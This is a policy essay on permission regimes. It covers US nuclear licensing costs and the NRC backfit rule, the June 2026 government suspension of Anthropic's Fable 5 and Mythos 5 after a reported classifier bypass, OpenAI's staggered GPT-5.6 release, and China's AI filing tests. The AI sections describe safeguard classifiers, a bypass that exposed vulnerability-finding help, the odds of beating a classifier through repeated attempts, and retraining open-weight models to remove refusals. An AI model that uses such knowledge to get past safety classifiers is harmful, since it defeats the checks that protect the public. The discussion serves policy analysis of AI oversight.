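Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined the "overnight" costs of 107 US plants, which leave out interest. The cost per unit of capacity more than doubled with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity. It also rose within each of the four standard designs they examined separately, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

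One study divided the cost of a standard plant into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. The reactor design stayed the same, but the plant's cost rose steeply. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. The compilers of the government cost database blamed rapid growth in safety rules, along with rework, changing designs, inspections and low morale, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

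Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated how much of the cost increase was due to safety rules, but only for the containment building, whose direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Their model adds up the cost of materials and labour for each part of the structure. It calculates labour cost per cubic metre by dividing the hourly wage by the volume a worker installs in an hour. Concrete workers' hourly output fell by about half between 1976 and 1987, so at an unchanged wage this cost would have roughly doubled.

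The researchers then assigned each change to a likely cause:

| Cause | Approximate share of the rise, 1976–2017 |
|---|---|
| Safety staff and procedures interrupting work on site | 30% |
| Research and new designs | 30% |
| Declining performance on site that rules did not directly require, such as crews waiting for tools | 40% |

The 30% for safety rules is a share of the containment's cost increase, not the whole plant's. The containment's direct cost was only 3–4% of the plant's total in 1976 and 1987. The categories also overlap, because designers had safety in mind too. Passive cooling in Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor required a gap between the steel shell and the concrete around it, so the shell had to support itself and was five times as thick as in 1987. That thickness contributed more than any other single factor to the cost increase after 1987, yet it counts as research and design.

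Crews at two recent AP1000 projects, Vogtle in Georgia and VC Summer in South Carolina, also installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed. The owners of VC Summer abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9bn. Vogtle's two reactors cost more than $30bn, compared with the $14bn its owners first expected.

### Costs in other countries

Other countries license reactors too, and their costs did not all follow the American pattern. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers overnight costs for 349 reactors, 58% of all those ever built, in Canada, France, India, Japan, South Korea, the US and West Germany. Costs rose much more slowly in many of these countries than in the US, and in some periods they fell, most clearly in South Korea. The paper concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent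 tendency to become more expensive.

In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) accused Lovering and colleagues of choosing data selectively, for example by ignoring problems with the French figures, and objected to their use of overnight costs. Both sides had positions to defend, since Koomey, Hultman and Grubler had published earlier studies of rising costs in the US and France, and Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power. Eash-Gates and colleagues add that independently verified cost data from Japan and South Korea are mostly missing.

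The objection about interest matters especially for permission requirements, because overnight costs leave out much of the cost of delay. Interest made up about 35% of the total cost of US plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% of the cost of those begun a decade later. At those shares, a plant with an overnight cost of $3.5bn would have cost a total of $5.4bn in the earlier period and $10bn in the later one. Interest rates also rose over those years, so delay explains only part of the difference, and licensing caused only part of the delay.

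The international figures show that a country can license reactors without a steep rise in overnight costs. They don't show that American licensing was harmless, because the comparison doesn't measure how strict each country's rules were. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus says delays and costs jumped after Three Mile Island at plants then under construction, about a third of the US fleet. That would be consistent with sudden rule changes doing more damage than licensing itself. But other studies that Eash-Gates and colleagues cite found that US costs were already rising before the 1979 accident.

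### Equipment, review and redesign

People arguing about the cost of nuclear safety often treat three costs as one: safety equipment, the regulator's review, and design changes after construction has started.

The certification of NuScale's small reactor is the usual example of an expensive review. The company applied at the end of 2016, the NRC finished its technical review in August 2020, and the certification took effect in early 2023. NuScale says it spent more than $500m and two million labour hours preparing the application. Some of that money went on engineering and tests that any responsible designer would need, so $500m overstates what the permission requirement added. The certificate did not authorise anyone to build a plant. NuScale later increased the reactor's output, which required a further approval, granted in 2025. Its first planned US customer, a group of utilities, had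 cancelled its project in 2023 after the expected cost rose.

| Cost | Example | What the evidence can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety equipment | The AP1000's thicker containment shell | Safety from other design goals |
| Review | NuScale's six-year certification | The NRC's demands from tests the company needed anyway |
| Redesign during construction | Rework at plants begun in the 1970s | New rules from incomplete designs and poor management |

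The three costs have different remedies. A faster review does not lower the price of steel, and a cheaper containment does not help an owner who has to change a half-built plant. Redesign may be the most wasteful of the three because the owner pays twice for the same part and pays interest while crews wait. Nobody has measured its cost separately, and some of it is included in the indirect costs that made up 72% of the increase up to 1987.

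### The backfit rule

Regulators keep learning about hazards after they license a plant. They need some power to make old plants safer, but owners couldn't predict their costs if regulators could demand any improvement at any time. The US compromise is the backfit rule, which limits when the NRC can require backfits. A *backfit* is a change to a plant's equipment, design or procedures that the NRC requires after approving the plant, because of a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. For recent plants, the rule's protection starts with the construction permit.

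NRC staff and plant owners used to disagree about what counted as a backfit. In a 1980s review, GAO called for a precise definition and said utilities should have to comply with new demands only if a designated official had imposed them based on a documented analysis. The NRC adopted a backfit rule in 1985.

Under the current text of *Backfitting* in the eCFR, the NRC must show that a backfit would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justifies the cost at that plant. The NRC considers costs such as installation, lost operating time and construction delay, and whether the change would make the plant more complicated, since complexity can reduce safety.

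An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would expose the public to 10 million person-rem of radiation. One person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person. A device that halves the chance prevents an average of 50 person-rem a year, or 1,500 over the plant's remaining 30 years. If the regulator values each person-rem avoided at $5,000, the benefit is $7.5m, so a $5m device would pass the cost test and a $20m one would fail. A full analysis would also count other losses, such as evacuated land. The result depends heavily on the estimated chance of an accident, which is very uncertain.

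Cost does not count when a plant is breaking existing rules, when it needs the change to provide "adequate protection", or when the NRC is redefining what is adequate. A federal appeals court struck down the 1985 version of the rule in 1987 because it could have let the NRC weigh costs against adequate protection. The NRC issued a corrected version in 1988.

After Fukushima, these exceptions let the NRC issue two orders without having to pass the cost test. According to an NRC list of its backfit decisions, it justified a 2012 order for reliable containment vents, which release pressure before the building fails, as necessary for adequate protection, and it exempted an order for instruments in spent-fuel pools from the rule altogether. A 2013 order for vents that would still work after the fuel had been damaged did have to pass the test, and the NRC relied partly on a qualitative argument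 about the value of having several independent barriers.

The rule makes the NRC weigh the cost of only some new controls, and it does not reopen the requirements in the original licence. Even so, it comes closer than the other regimes described so far to requiring an assessment of what each control costs and prevents. Drug regulators also have to weigh new evidence about products already on sale, but they mainly consider the drug's benefits and risks to patients.

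### Faster licensing since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). He argued that the NRC guards against remote risks without properly weighing the downsides of caution, and that charging applicants by the hour rewards slow review. The order sets review deadlines, which US drug regulators have had since 1992. The NRC gets at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and a year for an application to keep an existing one running. The order would enforce these deadlines by capping the fees the NRC can recover.

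The order also directed the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations by 23 November 2026. In March 2026 officials said they were on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). But by September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the main reactor licensing rule for February 2027.

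Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a rule that starts hearings during the technical review and leaves the licensing standards unchanged. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes another rule that lets applicants use results from government test reactors, although they must still explain how the commercial plant differs.

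The licensing rule proposed in July 2026 would go further by narrowing the NRC's grounds for changing a certified design and giving owners more freedom to depart from it during construction. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC cited Vogtle, where some changes that needed its approval may not have mattered for safety. The agency says the whole package could save it and the industry up to $1.86bn, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), but that is its own forecast for a rule it wants to adopt.

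Other proposals would change the safety requirements themselves. One would drop the rule that plants keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" even when they are below the legal limits. The NRC's reason, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, is that the rule can add cost "without a measurable safety benefit". But harm from very low doses would be hard to measure even if it were real. The rule is based on the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. The executive order calls that assumption unsound, but the US National Academies endorsed it in 2006. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025) reported that the NRC also proposed phasing out its aircraft assessment rule in December 2025. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance schedule dates the final version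 to April 2026.

| Change | What it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Faster contested hearings | Review | Final, October 2026 |
| Use of government test data | Review | Final, October 2026 |
| Narrower grounds for changing certified designs | Redesign | Proposed, July 2026 |
| End of "as low as is reasonably achievable" | Safety standard | Proposed, July 2026 |
| End of the aircraft assessment rule | Safety standard | Final, April 2026 |

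### The first decisions

The NRC approved construction of a 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, in September 2026. The review took 14 months, four months less than scheduled, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). In November the agency approved four Xe-100 reactors at Long Mott, Texas, on an 18-month schedule. Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) reported that this was the NRC's third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year.

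These reviews were faster than NuScale's certification, but the two are only loosely comparable. A construction permit needs less detail than a finished design, and both projects still need operating licences before they can load fuel. The NRC had also approved the Clinch River site in 2019, so the 14 months don't include that step. Most of the new rules can't have sped up the reviews, because both were well under way or finished before the rules were final. Staff priorities, management and pressure from the White House are more likely explanations.

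None of these plants has been built, so it is too early to say whether the faster reviews are cheaper overall. A fault that reviewers miss could force a redesign later. It will take much longer to learn whether the faster reviews make plants less safe. Suppose hurried reviews doubled each reactor's yearly chance of a severe accident from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000. The five reactors at Clinch River and Long Mott would still have a combined chance of only about 0.4% of a severe accident over 40 years. Even with hundreds of drugs approved before and after a deadline to compare, researchers still disagree about the result. For reactors, the earlier evidence will have to come from what inspectors find during construction, how often owners need to change approved designs, and what operating reviews reveal.

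## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Congress has not created a licensing system for AI models, as it has for nuclear reactors, but in June 2026 the US government used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models that were already in use. Claude Fable 5 was available to anyone, and Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. Both went offline on 12 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an extra classifier. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the suspension was the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model (one at or near the most capable of its time).

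### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on models with advanced hacking abilities. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose.

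The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore can't cite the framework as authority for a licence, but the order doesn't forbid licences under other laws, and a separate clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

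Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two models have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Mythos 5 went to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets organisations responsible for critical software use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards because those partners need its hacking skills.

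Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. If a classifier flags a request by mistake, the user still gets an answer from the weaker model, which is better than a refusal.

Anthropic also gave the cybersecurity classifiers a *safety margin*. They deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that anyone who gets slightly past them should still reach only harmless content. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. On launch day, Fortune (2026) reported that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any handover to Opus. Up to one session in 20 therefore lost some of the model's ability, although some of those sessions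 presumably included requests that Anthropic meant to block.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AISI, private testers and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. None had found a *universal* bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrower bypasses, and it kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate them.

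### How a bypass led to the directive

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already strained. Earlier in the spring, the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting summarised by Herrera and Nolan. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

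Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

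The two sides describe the next day differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Another told Politico that officials had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate and that export controls were "a last resort", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1pm call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and revealed no flaw in the safeguards, and that other models could do the same things.

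The directive, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21pm. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model in any country. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so by about 10pm it had switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

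### An export licence that worked as a recall

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told Congress in July that this letter had no such review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

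*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes at least two unusual features of the directive's legal basis. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the directive covered foreigners everywhere. The directive also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the same bureau had said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the underlying technology is not transferred.

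Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best available reply, that access might slowly transfer the technology. A rival with enough of a model's answers can use them to train a copy, a practice called distillation. The essay finds this reply unconvincing, because people can also reverse-engineer ordinary compiled programs, and the "deemed export" rule for foreigners inside the US excludes such programs. On 23 June a customer with staff in Canada asked a federal court to strike the directive down.

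Export law was also a poor fit for the problem. It controls who may have something, but the government was worried about a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, which an American criminal could have exploited as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the directive would have left Fable 5 running unchanged for US citizens and permanent residents. The bypass became useless to everyone only because the company could not tell its users apart and suspended the model for all of them. The directive's permission requirement therefore worked in practice as a power to recall the model.

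The directive also covered Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted partners and lacked most of the safeguards that the bypass defeated. Covering Mythos 5 makes more sense if officials' real concern was Anthropic's choice of partners, but that reason does not appear in the public record of the letter.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by 14 June for talks, which ended two days later with the controls still in place. According to press accounts, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build.

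On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5.

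Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Some need for government consent remained after the licence requirement ended. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would get Mythos 5.

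The main technical change was a new classifier trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may reveal something, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. That limit on detail matters because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker making 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Opus 4.8 answers those instead.

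### Which facts rest on Anthropic's account

Much of the technical story comes from the company whose product was under suspicion.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The directive barred foreign nationals from both models | Anthropic, a US official and the published letter |
| Anthropic could not check nationality quickly | Anthropic; news reports repeat it |
| Weaker models could do what Amazon's report showed | Anthropic's tests; one outside expert who read the report called the help routine |
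| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic alone |
| Harmless requests now trigger the safeguards more often | Anthropic, which has no reason to exaggerate it |
| Nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5 by 30 June | Anthropic alone |
| Government testers thought the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic's summary of their view |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) includes the US official's confirmation, and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

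The last row of the table raises a question about the government's stated reason for the directive. The testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. When members of Congress asked whether a phone call from Amazon had prompted the directive, Kessler replied that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the body that assesses models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers also thought highly of the safeguards that were running on 12 June. Both accounts could be true, because the researchers may have examined the old safeguards only after the directive, or thought them strong but not strong enough for a model with these abilities. Lutnick's announcement does not resolve this, and Fox Business found it unclear which changes had persuaded officials to lift the controls.

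### Whether the directive prevented harm

The first two of the four questions for comparing safety rules have fairly clear answers here. Fable 5's classifiers and the vetting of Mythos 5's users reduced the harm, as did the shutdown while it lasted. Anthropic did not need anyone's consent to release the models. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the 9 June launch and had met no objection. From 12 June, Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's consent to continue.

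It is less clear what that consent depended on, because neither the directive nor the later announcements stated a test that Fable 5 had to pass. An administration official told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. That rule is based on a model's ability and doesn't specify how good its safeguards must be.

Anthropic's main evidence that the shutdown prevented little comes from testing other models. In Amazon's report, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit it. Anthropic says that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also says that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie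 Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She said the government's response seemed out of line with the report's contents, and she thought defenders need this kind of help from AI.

If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have switched to another model that evening. Lutnick's directive could not have stopped anyone from using Kimi.

The test shows that what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 was ordinary, but not that the same technique would have produced only ordinary results on harder targets, where the underlying model is far ahead of the others. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability specific to Mythos and reached only into the safety margin. That may well be right, but Anthropic built the safeguards, chose the comparison and reported the result. In a stronger test, independent experts would use the technique on tasks that the weaker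 models fail.

The best argument for what officials did is that they had no such result on 12 June. They had a report of a failed safeguard on a model whose maker had said for months that its unrestricted version was too dangerous for the public. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that an official also blamed the company's "recklessness".

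Uncertainty can justify a short pause for testing, but the justification weakens as results come in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shutdown costs $20m a day and that a serious bypass would do $2bn of harm a day. A pause is then worthwhile if officials think the chance that the bypass is serious is above 1%. If testing lowers their estimate to 0.1%, each further day prevents an average of $2m of harm and still costs $20m. Comparing models doesn't take long, and Anthropic was already citing GPT-5.5 on the first evening. Officials may have had reasons to distrust the company's comparison, but they had their own testers at CAISI. To justify a shutdown of two and a half weeks, they needed evidence that the bypass was dangerous, and they have not published any.

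The directive probably sped up the fix. Anthropic thought the bypass was minor and had spent 12 June arguing that it was not a flaw, so without the pressure it would likely have given a new classifier lower priority. But the benefit of a faster fix depends on how much harm it prevents, and this fix also made the model less useful to programmers. It is also doubtful that a shutdown was necessary. Commerce could have set a deadline for a stricter classifier and left Fable 5 running, although officials say they tried persuasion first without success.

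The suspension also affects other developers. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they skip the voluntary path in the June order. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Supporters can count this as a gain, since outside testers will see more before each release. Critics see a voluntary scheme becoming compulsory without a statute, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) noted that within days some were calling the controls a licensing regime.

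### What the suspension cost

The clearest harm was that users lost Fable 5 for about 18 days. Anthropic described it as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The harm to each person was limited because Opus 4.8 was still available and nobody had used Fable 5 for more than a few days. Businesses that had built it into their software had more trouble. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to trace every internal tool that might call either model and to work out which foreign employees could reach them. It warned that switching to another model could require a separate compliance review.

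The approved American organisations lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign partners lost it for longer. Anthropic had chosen both groups to find and repair flaws in important software, so the suspension took away a defensive tool. Nobody has published an estimate of how many repairs it delayed.

There is no public figure for lost revenue. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, named the June restrictions as an example of government action that could harm its business and warned that similar measures could bring "significant reputational harm". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of losses. The additional false positives are a lasting problem, but Anthropic has not said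 how many there are.

### OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return, OpenAI began a restricted release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The company had shown the models to the government before launch. According to a report cited by TechSpot, two White House offices had raised concerns, and the administration thought a staggered release would give intelligence agencies time to spot threats before hostile governments and criminals got the model. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the first group at around 20 organisations. OpenAI sent officials the names and received feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

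OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, to refuse forbidden hacking requests. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), classifiers also check the model's answers as it writes them and can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. The company had already used more than 700,000 hours of computing to run automated attacks against these safeguards. It used the preview, which limited access to the model, to let human experts continue the attacks and to see how often the safeguards obstructed legitimate work.

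After CAISI ran further tests, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would make the models generally available two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called this a green light from the administration. A White House official objected, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that companies alone decide when to release. That is formally correct, but OpenAI had agreed to the preview two weeks after the suspension of Anthropic's two models.

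OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for a product they had never used, whereas Anthropic's customers lost one that some had already built into their work. A check before release disrupts users less than a recall of the same length, which is an argument for prior approval. But the pre-release check had no published criteria and no appeal. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, complained of an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules. Both object to the lack of rules, which a statute could supply while keeping the check.

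Anthropic takes roughly that position. It said in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the administration was making major policy in private letters to single companies. Members of Congress had already told Lutnick, in an 18 June letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), that he had imposed "a license requirement on the public distribution" of an AI model.

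### A scale for the severity of bypasses

A statutory process would need a test for when a bypass justifies action. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its current proposal scores each bypass on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or existing tools can do the same | Significantly speeds up even experts |
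| Breadth | Works for a narrow target | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Widely known and available online |

The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the bypass could do damage. For the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

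On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models matched the results, and probably low on the second. An agreed scale would have given the two sides something specific to dispute on 12 June. The scale could also provide the condition for consent that the directive lacked. For example, a law could let a regulator suspend a model only when a bypass scores above some level, and require the regulator to lift the suspension once the developer lowers the score.

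The proposal leaves out much of what such a law would need. Anthropic has not said how to combine the four scores. If they were added, a bypass that is easy to use and widely known but adds nothing to existing tools might get a middling total, although it does no extra harm. Multiplying the gain by the other scores would avoid this, since a gain near zero would keep the product near zero. The draft also doesn't specify who assigns the scores. If developers do, they will grade their own failures, as Boeing in effect did with MCAS. If a regulator does, it will need testers who can work within hours. Amazon's position shows how hard the choice is, since it reported the bypass, invests in Anthropic and is helping to write the scale.

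Scoring also takes time, so officials will still have to act on a guess in the first hours. The law could allow a suspension of a few days on suspicion alone and require a score for anything longer.

### Models with public weights

The classifier that settled the dispute over Fable 5 works because Anthropic runs the model on computers it controls or through cloud companies it has contracts with, so every request passes through the classifier. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without a classifier and retrain that copy to remove its built-in refusals.

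In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, says he thinks the administration accepted Fable 5 only after Anthropic had explained the classifiers at length, and that this approach "will never work for open-source models". He expects officials to turn to those models next, and recommends research into removing dangerous skills from a model so thoroughly that nobody can easily train them back in. He leaves open whether that is possible.

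His argument also limits how well the severity scale works for models with public weights. Anyone with the skill to retrain such a model can remove every safeguard, and the developer can't send out a new classifier to stop them. Breadth would be high by default, so the score would depend almost entirely on how much the model can do that others can't. A regulator applying the scale consistently would allow the release of models that add little to existing tools and block the most capable ones, however carefully their developers had trained them to decline harmful requests.

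## China: filing and testing before public release

Since 2023 China has had a written test for AI services, which the US government's June 2026 directive lacked. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, applies the test before a service opens to the public. It mostly covers what a chatbot says about politics, social groups and other people's rights, and has little to do with the hacking skills that worried American officials.

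### A filing that works as a licence

The legal basis is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public is exempt. Services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce prohibited content, such as incitement to subversion or separatism. Providers must also prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property.

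Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators seem to read this as covering nearly every public chatbot and image generator.

To file something usually means to notify an office and carry on. The CAC's earlier register of recommendation algorithms worked that way, since a 2022 rule gave providers ten working days *after* launch to file. Article 17 refers to that rule and doesn't tell anyone to wait. For generative AI, however, the CAC added a second and much harder procedure. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced it together from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. Bit Wise is a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The usual sequence is:

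1. The company makes the ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality.
2. It submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives the provincial internet office test accounts, so that testers can question the model before launch.
4. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and the testers try again.
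5. The file goes up to the CAC, which publishes a filing number once it is satisfied.

The lawyers disagreed on some points, such as whether every provincial office runs its own tests. The Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, confirms the last step. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity 2026* that both filings were still required in 2026.

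Scholars have disagreed about whether this process is registration or licensing. The legal scholar Angela Zhang reported lawyers' view that many firms now merely register. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argued that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. A rule that keeps a service offline until an agency issues a number is a permission requirement, whatever the Measures call it. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules, and Apple had to remove more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store in the summer of 2023.

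Apps that only call a model the CAC has already accepted go through a simpler process. They register with the local internet office and must display the model's name and filing number. This is closer to a general permit, because the regulator has already examined the riskiest part.

### The test and its pass marks

The CAC's first draft of the Measures, in April 2023, would have required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Scholars objected publicly and companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). The final text requires providers only to take effective measures to improve truth and accuracy.

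A later technical document, TC260-003, supplied the numbers. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says it sets a clear benchmark for the Article 17 assessment. Its successor, the national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has been in force since 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

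| What the company checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data after filtering | At least 4,000 items of each type by hand, and 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
| Answers to risky questions | At least 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 or more | 90% free of all 31 listed risks |
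| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more | At most 5% refused |

The main text of the standard sets the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% mark for answers. The other figures are in an appendix marked "for reference", although it also explains when to judge a service non-compliant. Companies must update the question banks monthly and a list of at least 10,000 keywords weekly.

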